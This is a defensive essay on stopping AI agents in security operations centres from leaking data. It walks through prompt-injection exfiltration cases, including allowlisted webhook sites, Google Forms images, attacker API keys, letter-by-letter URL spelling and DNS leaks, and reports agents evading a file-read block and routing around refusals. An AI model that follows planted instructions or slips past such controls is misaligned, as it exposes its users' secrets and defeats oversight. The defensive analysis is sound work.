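On June 17, 2026, Splunk (2026) disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-20265) in its AI Toolkit, an add-on that brings machine learning and AI agents to its SIEM. The toolkit had a domain allowlist, but by default it did not restrict agents' requests to approved domains. A user without the "admin" or "power" role could make the toolkit send web requests to an attacker's server, and those requests could carry data out.

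Splunk fixed the flaw in version 5.7.4, so only earlier versions are affected. Customers who could not upgrade had to check two settings, one that lists the approved domains and one that turns enforcement on. When enforcement is off, agents can connect to any domain, even if an administrator has written a careful list. Splunk told customers who could not change the settings to turn off or remove the toolkit.

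Splunk rated the flaw 4.3 out of 10, or medium. The score reflects an attack that is easy to carry out over a network without another user's help but requires an account. Splunk counted the loss of confidentiality as low and expected no damage to data or services. That rating has to cover every customer, and it may be too low for a SOC whose agent has a cloud key pair in its context.

The attack requires an account, which would seem to rule out an intruder who can only write log entries. That intruder might use planted text to make the agent send the request, but Splunk described only the attack by a logged-in user. Gabriel Nitu of Splunk found the flaw. The company published no detection rule with the advisory, so customers would have to search their own records of outgoing requests to find out whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

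NVD's *CVE-2026-20265 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists the weakness as an insecure default, meaning the software is unsafe until somebody changes the setting. A SOC can test any product for this by asking the agent to fetch a page from a server that should not be on the list.

### Permitted sites that accept anyone's data

An allowlist can work as intended and still let data reach an attacker. Google's Antigravity is a code editor whose agents can open web pages in a browser, which by default can visit only the domains on a list. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack from November 2025 in which a user gives the agent a web guide to connecting to a business application. The guide contains an instruction hidden in one-point type. The agent follows it, collects some of the user's code and their cloud credentials,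 adds them to an address on webhook.site, which is on the default list, and opens that address in the browser.

Developers test software with webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. Google had put the site on the default list of allowed sites, so the browser opened the page.

The agent also bypassed a restriction on what it could read. The credentials were in a file that its file-reading tool was blocked from opening, so it printed the file with a terminal command. An agent can bypass an egress restriction the same way if the restriction covers only one tool. PromptArmor found three more ways to get data out of Antigravity without using the browser.

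Google warned users about data theft when they first opened its Antigravity editor. Willison noted that Google also listed the problem as a known issue it was working to fix. PromptArmor thought it very unlikely that users would check every action, because Antigravity encourages them to run several agents in the background and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for review.

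Webhook.site is easy to take off the list, but attackers can also collect stolen data through ordinary business sites. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, let its pages load images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can save data in the address of an image request. In January 2026, Willison described how an attacker's email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

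Two days later he described an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. By default, Cowork could connect only to certain domains, including the one for Anthropic's API, where customers can upload files. PromptArmor's planted instruction included an API key from the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent used that key to upload the victim's files, and the attacker could then download them.

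Restricting the agent to a list of exact addresses would not have stopped the Cowork attack, because every customer uploads files to the same address. The software would also have had to replace the attacker's key with the company's own.

### A gateway that accepted the wrong token

Some agents run in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only way out is a gateway that allows or blocks each connection. In Claude Desktop, whether a connection is allowed could depend on a token, a signed piece of text that records what its holder may do.

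Tenet's researchers found that the gateway accepted tokens from other environments. According to SC Media, an attacker could put a token with broad permissions from their own environment in a document, along with a planted instruction. When the victim asked Claude to analyse the document, it presented the attacker's token, and the gateway let the data out even though the network sandbox was on. Anthropic patched the flaw before Tenet's talk in August 2026.

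The token was presumably genuine, so the gateway needed to check both its signature and that it belonged to the environment making the request. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem, which is to require a token with each request, fails if the attacker can supply the token.

### Spelling out a secret with page requests

Anthropic designed its web fetch tool to stop Claude from putting private data into a web address. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it or it had appeared in search results or on a page Claude had already fetched. If a planted instruction told Claude to add the user's answers to the end of an attacker's address, the tool refused to open it because that exact address had not appeared before.

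On July 9, 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul published a way around this rule (Willison, 2026). Paul built a website whose pages contained links for each letter of the alphabet, with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time. Claude opened the page for the first letter, found new links there, and continued. Every address it opened had appeared on a page it had already fetched, but the sequence spelled out the user's name. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. His site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the trap harder for others to notice.

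The tool could request pages but not submit anything. dyb's *The Read-Only Lie* argues that this limit gave little protection because the path of each request carried information out. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself. The company stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it fetches.

That fix may not be enough for an agent that reads logs. In September 2025 Willison pointed out that the developer version of the tool also accepted addresses from user messages and from the results of some other tools. Developers often paste untrusted text into both. An intruder could therefore write two complete addresses into a log entry, one for the agent to open if host B is in the case file and one if it is not. The agent would not have to build an address or follow a link.

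Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that some risk remains and recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that is not sensitive. Developers worried about leaks can turn the tool off, limit it to certain domains, or cap the number of requests.

### OpenAI's rule for links

OpenAI uses a different test for whether an address is safe. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, January 28, 2026) describes a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens a link or loads an image, the software checks whether the crawler has already seen that exact address. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain the user's private data, and the agent can open it automatically. If it has not, the software either tells the agent to try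 another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

OpenAI's rule would stop the simplest image leaks, because no crawler could have recorded an address that ends with text from the victim's chat. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* states that the rule also applies to searches and page visits in Deep Research, the agent that ShadowLeak attacked, and to page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

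Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement, but he described a way around such checks in 2023, and OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he writes that an attacker could publish 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, and wait for the crawler to record them. The attacker could then plant text directing the agent to open the matching page for each character of a secret.

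The number of pages determines how much the attacker learns from each request. If the agent chooses one of N pages, the request carries log₂ N bits. Keys distinguish capital letters from lowercase ones and may include a few symbols, so the attacker needs about 64 pages to have one for each possible character. Each request then carries 6 bits, or one character, and the key pair from the invented incident, which has about 60 characters, takes about 60 requests. With 4,096 pages, one for every possible pair of characters, it takes about 30.

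Rehberger suggests refusing to open the same address twice in a session, or keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a second request never reaches the attacker. Either defense would make the simple version of the attack fail whenever a character repeats. The attacker could respond by using a program to generate and publish a separate set of 64 pages for each position in the key pair, 3,840 pages in all.

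A cap on requests helps more here than with email, where one message can hold everything. An agent that could open only ten pages per investigation would leak only ten characters of the key pair through the 64-page version, but it could still leak the three-digit detection threshold. Leaking the answer about host B takes a single request, so neither a cap nor a ban on repeat visits would stop it.

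Rehberger also doubts that every team at OpenAI will remember to use the check in every product, and some of the company's apps lacked the earlier check.

### Requests that the list never checks

Data can leak before or after the software checks an address. For example, OpenAI points out that a page on an approved site can redirect the agent to another site. If the software checks only the first address, an attacker can route the request through a trusted domain to their own server. The software has to check every redirect or refuse to follow any.

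A DNS lookup can leak a secret even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. A program usually looks up a website's name before connecting to it, so a firewall that inspects only connections acts after any secret in the name has been sent. A proxy can prevent this by checking the name against its list of approved names before looking it up, provided that the agent's own computer cannot make lookups. An internal DNS server that answers only for approved names also prevents this leak from scripts and other programs.

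Chat services and link scanners can also fetch a link for the agent. The company's firewall checks only the connection to the service, not the request the service then makes. PromptArmor reports that OpenClaw, an agent people can use through the messaging app Telegram, is exposed by default to leaks through link previews. The EchoLeak attack used the same weakness in Microsoft Teams.

### New controls for coding agents

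Tenet's free tool, agent-jackstop, is a set of configurations for Claude Code and Cursor. It blocks any outgoing connection not on an allowlist, requires a person to approve every command, and prevents programs that the agent launches from reading folders that normally hold cloud and login keys. It also instructs the agent to treat logs and tool results as untrusted. Only this last measure depends on the model following instructions, so it is the easiest for planted text to defeat.

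Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, reports that Tenet's false error reports worked 85% of the time in tests covering more than 100 organisations. The allowlist in agent-jackstop would interrupt that attack at two points, when the agent tried to download the malicious package and when the package tried to send the stolen keys. Sentry instead filtered out one string from Tenet's attack. That works like a blocklist, so an attacker could get around the filter by rewording the text.

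The allowlist would not have stopped Tenet's attack through Cloudflare's log, though the approval step might have. The tool supports only two coding agents, so a SOC that uses a vendor's triage agent would have to get similar restrictions from the vendor or build them around the agent. Tenet told SC Media that sandboxes are not enough, and recommends software that monitors what an agent is about to do and can block it. The company sells this kind of protection.

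NVIDIA's open-source sandbox OpenShell gives each program its own allowlist. For instance, a program for downloading code might be allowed to reach GitHub, while a script the agent just wrote might have no network access. This is useful for agents that need to run scripts, because a single allowlist for the whole computer would give the script every connection that any program needed.

OpenShell can also decrypt some web requests and check the path after the domain, so a rule could distinguish the SOC's Slack webhook from an attacker's. OpenShell records every connection it refuses, including the destination, the program that tried to connect and the reason for the refusal. These records could reveal a failed attack to the SOC before the intruder tries different wording.

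### What governments recommend

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) gives the most specific official advice on egress. It recommends sending outside connections from MCP systems through a filtering proxy or a data loss prevention product (software that looks for sensitive data on its way out), with rules that name specific addresses and methods of access. A SOC could, for example, let an agent read one page of a threat intelligence service without letting it submit anything there. Such an allowlist of exact addresses is stronger than the domain lists in many agent products.

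The NSA prefers that organisations run MCP servers on their own computers when private data is involved, and advises scanning the network for MCP services with unrestricted connections in or out. It cautions that proxies designed to interpret MCP traffic are still immature.

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an incomplete or outdated allowlist can give agents more access than anyone intended. If software checks permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that should no longer apply, so the software needs to check permissions at each use. The agencies also include outgoing network connections among the high-stakes actions that a person should approve, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

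The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. This is hard to reconcile with how SOCs use agents, because case files are sensitive almost by definition. A SOC that followed the advice literally could not let an agent investigate real incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave less restrictive advice later, on July 24, when it encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their security, starting with lower-risk uses and giving each agent the fewest permissions it needs. For a SOC, that might mean starting with an agent that reads alerts and has no outbound tool.

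### The invented incident under each restriction

The table shows which secrets the intruder could still obtain through each channel. "All" means the answer about host B, the cloud key pair and the detection threshold.

It assumes that the agent obeys the planted text and that nobody checks its messages. The intruder has a website and can open accounts with public services, but cannot read the SOC's tickets, chat or email. The ticketing system displays plain text. The chat service fetches posted links, and the email program loads outside images.

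| Restriction | Ticket | Chat | Email | Webhook | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outbound tool | None | None | None | None | None |
| Recipient fixed in the connector | None | All, through a link preview | All, through an image | None | None for a hash; all if the service visits links or makes live DNS lookups |
| Allowlist of exact addresses or accounts | None | All, through a link preview | All, through an image | None | None if the SOC chose the pages; if any public page counts, the host B answer and threshold quickly, the key pair slowly |
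| Allowlist of domains | All, if the agent can use the intruder's account on the same service | All, through a link preview or the intruder's own workspace | All, through an image | All, if the intruder has an account with the same provider | All, if a permitted site saves or forwards what it receives |
| Blocklist | All | All | All | All | All |

If the SOC turns off link previews and reads the agent's email as plain text, the chat and email entries in the second and third rows become "None", unless an analyst clicks a link. Neither change removes anything the agent needs for an investigation.

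The ticket entries in the same two rows would become "All" if the SOC copied its queue to a help desk that outsiders can use.

Lookups are the hardest channel to close without removing the lookup tool. An agent that can only check hashes with one fixed service is safe under these assumptions, but it can't investigate an unfamiliar website.

### What blocking costs during an incident

An allowlist of exact addresses suits an agent that reads news or documentation, because other people have usually visited those pages first. But a SOC often needs to examine addresses that nobody has seen before, such as a phishing link unique to one recipient or an intruder's day-old server. OpenAI's rule would treat both as unverified, so a security agent following it would need a person's help with many of the links most worth checking.

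Too many refusals can also weaken the restriction. OpenAI warns that strict lists produce false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings. After approving thirty harmless lookups in a shift, an analyst may also approve one that contains a key pair.

A SOC can avoid some of these refusals by having ordinary software choose the lookups instead of the model. The software could extract every domain and file hash from the alert, look them all up before the agent reads anything, and give the agent the results with the evidence. Because the software submits the same items whatever is in the case file, the queries can't reveal whether the SOC knows about host B. Playbooks worked this way before agents, and this approach has the same weaknesses. It also can't look up a domain that the agent finds halfway through its work, though the software could repeat the process on each new batch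 of evidence.

Blocking an agent's messages can also delay a response. If the agent can write only to the analyst on call, that person has to pass on any message meant for the owner of an affected system, a cloud provider or a customer whose account the intruder is using. The fastest intruders spread within seconds, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that attackers increasingly use AI to prepare attacks and analyse stolen data. An email to a system's owner will rarely stop an intruder that quickly, but cutting the computer off from the network might, and an agent can request that without being able to write to anyone.

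That request may still need an outgoing connection, because many companies control their computers' security software through the vendor's cloud service. If the allowlist omits that service, the agent could be unable to isolate host A during an attack. The SOC should therefore rehearse its response with the restrictions on, and do so again when a vendor changes its addresses.

A SOC can measure how much a proposed allowlist would hinder investigations before enforcing it. For a few weeks, the proxy could let every request through but record which ones the list would have blocked. Analysts could then count how many of those requests had changed a verdict. If almost none had, the SOC could adopt the list with little effect on its investigations. If many had, it could add the missing services or move those lookups into software that the model does not control.

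Restricting where a triage agent can send data probably hinders its work little, since Google's agent works quickly without any listed tool for sending messages. The restriction is a bigger hindrance to an agent that investigates new phishing sites or deals with people outside the company, because it needs some freedom to choose where it sends data. The SOC can compensate by giving that agent access to less data. For example, an agent that examines a suspicious website doesn't need access to the case file for host A.

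## Restricting what an agent can send, and who approves it

An agent can leak a secret to a recipient on its allowlist. Suppose it opens a ticket asking the infrastructure team to rebuild host A, and copies the cloud key pair into the description. The SOC has approved that ticket queue, so the destination check lets the message through. But contractors can read the queue, and any of them could now get into the company's cloud account. To prevent this, the SOC has to control what the agent sends as well as where.

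### Removing secrets before the model reads them

Secret redaction software searches each log for text that looks like a password or key and replaces that text with a label, such as "Key 1". This has to happen before the model reads the log, because a planted instruction can't make the model reveal a key it never received. A filter on outgoing messages can miss a key that the model has encoded.

Many credentials have a recognisable format. The identifier in a cloud key pair often starts with the same few letters, and the secret half is a long random string that usually appears nearby. Pattern matching could therefore remove the key pair from the invented incident. It is less reliable for passwords made of ordinary words, or keys that a program has split across two log lines. It can also remove file hashes, which look like random strings too, and which the agent needs to identify malware.

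The software can use the same label wherever a particular key appears, as Pasquini and colleagues' defence did for text from outsiders. It could also keep the real key in a store that the agent can't open. The agent could then use a tool to disable "Key 1" without access to the key itself.

Redaction can't hide whether the defenders know about the break-in on host B. The case file might include the sentence "We have found the intruder only on host A." An intruder who also controls host B would learn that the defenders have missed the second break-in. The sentence doesn't mention host B, and nothing in it looks like a secret. Replacing machine names with labels wouldn't help, because the intruder would still see one machine on a list that should have two. The detection threshold is also hard to remove, since it is a pair of ordinary numbers in a file full of numbers.

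A company can instead decide which documents an assistant may use. Microsoft lets customers put sensitivity labels on files and block Copilot from summarising some of them, regardless of what text they contain. This works for a payroll spreadsheet that a security agent never needs, but not for the case file, which the agent has to read.

### Fixed fields and free text

The SOC could also limit the agent's messages to preset choices. To request a rebuild, the agent might choose a computer from the company's inventory, an action from a list and a level of urgency. Software would reject anything else, so the agent would have nowhere to paste a key.

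*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) ranks types of output by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text has no limit. If the inventory has 1,000 computers and the form offers eight actions and four levels of urgency, the agent can fill it in 32,000 ways, which is about 15 bits per ticket. The key pair has about 60 characters of 6 bits each, or 360 bits, so an intruder who could read the tickets would need about 24 of them to reconstruct it.

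An optional comments box would remove this protection, because the key pair would fit in one short comment. Even without one, the fixed form does little to hide whether host B is in the case file. A planted instruction could make the agent mark the ticket urgent if it is and routine if it is not. Microsoft points out that even the decision to call a tool can leak one bit if the attacker can see whether the call happened.

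The software has to enforce the form on the tool call itself. In Nakajima's tests, the strict answer format applied only to the final report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that an attacker can put an instruction in a field meant for a yes-or-no value, and they recommend checking each field's type and length. They are discussing data that tools return to a model, but the same check works on a message the model is about to send.

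Fixed fields suit routine requests, but some recipients need more detail. An engineer who receives only "host A, rebuild, urgent" may have to call the SOC to find out why, and if an intruder is using a customer's account, the customer needs a proper explanation.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control restricts what an agent can send based on where the contents came from, whereas redaction and fixed forms depend on what the message looks like. Software labels each piece of data, passes the labels on to anything the agent derives from it, and checks them before the agent acts.

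One label records whether an attacker could have written the data, and another records who may read it. In the invented incident, host A's web log is untrusted because the intruder writes to it. The SOC and the web team may read that log. The deployment log is trusted, and the SOC and the deployment team may read it. Only the SOC may read the analysts' notes.

The agent then writes a summary that draws on all three. The software marks the summary as untrusted because one of its sources was. It also limits the summary's readers to people who may read every source, which leaves only the SOC. When the agent tries to put the summary in the infrastructure queue, the software checks whether everyone who can read the queue may also read the summary. The contractors may not, so the software blocks the action.

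The result would be the same if the agent encoded the key pair or reworded the sentence about host A, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. This is its main advantage over redaction. But the infrastructure team still needs to be told to rebuild the server, so somebody has to release that part of the summary or send a separate request.

Costa and colleagues propose two rules. Under the first, an agent can take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Under the second, it can send data only to people who are allowed to read that data. A company can require outgoing messages to meet both rules or just one of them. Accepting either rule assumes that anything an agent sends while working from trusted data is meant to be shared. The agent could still send confidential notes to contractors by mistake, so a SOC that wants to prevent this has to apply the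 second rule to every outgoing message.

An agent also has to keep labels when it condenses its notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests of 49 combinations of memory systems and models. In 48 of them, the system kept a claim but dropped the restrictions on how the agent could use it. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

### How CaMeL and FIDES work

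A simple labelling system soon becomes too strict. Once the agent reads one line from the intruder's log, the system labels everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted, and the first rule blocks most of what it might do. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the tools. Both build on a design Willison proposed in 2023.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides an agent's work. One model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts particular items from the untrusted text, such as an email address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks a set of rules before every call. Planted text might make the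 second model extract the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program.

In Microsoft's FIDES, the planning model can choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the planner only a name for it, such as "result 1". The planner can pass that name to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about the text. It can also read the text directly, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as untrusted.

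This difference matters in a SOC because an investigator usually chooses each search after seeing the results of the last one. CaMeL's program can include branches for different results, much like a playbook, but the model has to write them before it sees any evidence. FIDES can react to something unexpected in a log, but after reading the log directly, it may need someone's approval to isolate a computer.

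FIDES can sometimes avoid this by asking the isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an address uploaded a program. The rules can let the planner act on the answer because one bit is too short to contain an instruction, though the attacker could still make the answer wrong.

Both designs can still leak information. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools FIDES calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data. If a SOC exempts lookups from the rules because they seem harmless, which of two domain names the agent looks up could also reveal whether host B is in the case file.

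### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. An attacker's text is hidden in some of the data, and GPT-4o ran the agents. An ordinary agent with no checks carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules off and none with them on. (AgentDojo itself counted three successes with the rules on, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was a real one.)

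The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding the untrusted text recovered some of the tasks that the rules had blocked, except in the travel setting. There, a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. Some failures were unavoidable under the rules. For instance, many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

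The security result also depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a SOC doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use. It would have to mark every field that an outsider might influence, which could block more work.

Other researchers' tests of CaMeL show a similar loss of usefulness. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with its data-flow rules off and 4 to 6 with them on. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the researchers' own system completed 59. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own systems and may not have tuned it as carefully as its designers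 would have.

A blocked attack is weaker evidence that a defense works if the agent also failed at its task. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that such failures accounted for much of CaMeL's protection in tests with the model MiniMax-M2.7. CaMeL usually retrieved the information for a task, then stopped before acting on it. CaMeL can also be expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

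Recent models resist AgentDojo's attacks so well that the benchmark may no longer show what the rules add. When Zhou and colleagues ran it, every attack failed even with the rules off. To simulate a better attacker, they changed their own system, ELBA, so that its models received the planted text as their instructions. Without the rules, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model, but with the rules on, none of the 735 attempts on each model did. This test is better evidence for a SOC because it shows what happens after an intruder has found wording that works.

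ELBA is one of several 2026 successors to CaMeL and FIDES. The model must write its actions as a Haskell program, and software rejects any program that could perform a forbidden type of action. Unlike in CaMeL, the model can write further steps after seeing some of the data. With the rules on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but took about three times as long to run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, also describes Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive parts of a tool call.

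Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT, a successor to CaMeL, on SOC work. It examines CaMeL's whole program before any of it runs, and can enforce rules about order, such as requiring human approval before the agent isolates a computer. The researchers wrote seven rules and, for each rule, one unsafe plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so this result is weak evidence of how often CaMeL would fail in practice. CaMeLoT also relies on CaMeL's own checks to control who may read a message.

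### Separating the reader from the sender

A SOC can split the work between two agents. One reads logs and has no outbound tools. The other can send messages but never reads logs, so planted text should not reach it directly. But the second agent relies on the first agent's summary to determine what to send, and that summary may pass on the attacker's instruction, as Seer's analysis did in Tenet's attack on Sentry.

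Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of some job applications on Slack. A second agent fetched the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. Neither agent's plan changed, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent Julie the Slack message and also emailed the data to the outside address.

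The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one input for instructions and a separate one for data, which the agent's planner can't read. Software blocks a request if its instructions include anything from a tool's output. For example, the agent that sends messages might receive the instruction "Send the attached text to Julie", with the text stored where its planner can't read it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% of the time with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the successful attacks when there was no protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might work on it.

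In a second benchmark, based on industrial maintenance, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. The total reduction was smaller for the two strongest models, at about 14 points.

This separation protects the choice of recipient better than the content. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any rules about who may read what. If the log-reading agent puts the cloud key pair in its summary, the sending agent will deliver it to the approved ticket queue without reading it. The SOC could prevent that by letting only fixed fields pass between the two agents, or by checking the summary's labels before the summary is sent.

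### What an approver needs to see

When the rules block a message that the SOC needs to send, a person can decide whether to release it. Microsoft uses this approach in Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it.

The approver should see the exact text that will go out, including the full address behind each link. The prompt should also show who can read the message, because an analyst may not realize from the name "infrastructure queue" that contractors have access. It should mark which parts of the message came from text that an outsider could have written. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the labels and origins of the data, since an attacker cannot change the labels. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action can be undone and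 asking for extra confirmation if it can't. Every outgoing message would need that confirmation, because sending can't be undone.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line. Some show only a question such as "Allow this action?"

An agent may also try another route after someone refuses a request. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. In a SOC, an agent that couldn't email a summary might try to put it in a ticket. Software should therefore apply a refusal to the data as well as to the tool call.

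### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval prompts when they see too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

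An attacker can also wear an approver down deliberately. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this by flooding a simulated approver with requests, and the attack succeeded every time. Limiting the number of requests reduced the success rate to 45–60%. The approver was a program with an assumed error rate, so the experiment measures how much such limits can help, not how a tired analyst behaves.

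Information-flow control can reduce approval prompts by asking a person only about actions that break a rule. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES and gave its planner the rules so that it could look for a plan that complied. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals across all the tasks it completed, roughly half as many as FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks.

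These figures make the rules look less burdensome than the earlier table does. For a company that would never let an ordinary agent send email without approval, the relevant comparison is between FIDES and an agent that keeps stopping to ask. Kolluri and colleagues make this comparison, but they assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one.

PRUDENTIA asks for approval less often by letting a person endorse a whole document as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each job. This would be dangerous with a log containing text planted by an attacker, because one mistaken click would turn that text into a trusted instruction. PRUDENTIA doesn't let people lift restrictions on who may read a document this way. The researchers thought that decision depended too much on the situation, so a person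 has to approve each message separately.

### A ticket that looks right

An alert analyst with a good prompt could still approve a harmful ticket. Suppose the agent in the invented incident writes: "Please rebuild host A. We have found the intruder only on this machine." As far as the analyst knows, the ticket is accurate and going to the right team. The second sentence seems helpful, because the engineers can use it to judge how much work to expect.

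To stop it, an analyst who doesn't know about host B would have to notice that the sentence reveals the limits of the investigation, and know that the ticketing system copies the queue to a help desk that outsiders can read. Nothing in the ticket indicates that copying. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may be outside the action itself.

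The SOC could give the analyst some of that information. Software could look up everyone who can read the queue, directly or through automatic copies, and show the list next to the message. It could also highlight any sentence about the scope of the investigation. The analyst might then delete the second sentence, since an engineer can rebuild host A without it.

A manipulated agent might disguise a key pair as a reference number, which the analyst approving its message could easily overlook. If software redacts the key before the agent reads the log, the agent has no key to disguise. Approval therefore works best after other controls have removed what a person is unlikely to spot.

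### Detecting a leak and replacing keys

A decoy credential is a key that looks valid but that no employee or program uses. The SOC plants it where an intruder or a manipulated agent might find it, and sets an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. If each log has a different decoy, the alarm also shows which log the key came from.

The SOC has to exempt the decoys from redaction, or the agent will never see them. It also has to keep the agent from testing the decoy keys, since that would set off the alarm. An alarm doesn't prove that the agent leaked the key, because an intruder may have read the log directly. The lack of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the agent leaked nothing, because the intruder may recognise the decoy, save it for later or want only the answer about host B.

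To investigate a leak, the SOC needs a record of each outgoing call with the full text, the recipient, the time and the person who approved it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the existing agent logs researchers replayed through a monitor rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. It recommends also recording where each piece of the agent's input came from, so that an investigator can trace a message back to the log entry that prompted it. The software around the model should write these records, because the model may misreport what it did, and should store them where the agent can't change them. Each record can include a hash of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable. Since the records may contain the same secrets as the messages, the SOC should encrypt the full text and restrict who can read it.

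Some agent software can rewind a session to an earlier point after a mistake. This may restore changed files, but it can't take back a web request or an email. Holding outgoing messages for a short check reduces such mistakes but adds some delay.

The SOC can limit the damage from a leaked key by disabling it and issuing a new one, and should do so even if nobody appears to have used the old key. Replacing the key doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to create another account, so the SOC also has to search the cloud provider's logs for everything done with the key after the leak. Every program that relied on the old key will need the new one. A SOC that has practised the change can make it quickly, without cutting off its own systems during an incident.

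The SOC can also change a leaked detection threshold, although a stricter one may bring more false alarms. It has no similar remedy for leaked findings, because the intruder will still know what the defenders had found. If a stolen summary shows that they know only about host A, the intruder may already have abandoned that machine. Analysts should then search for other compromised machines immediately and keep the results out of any channel the intruder might be reading.
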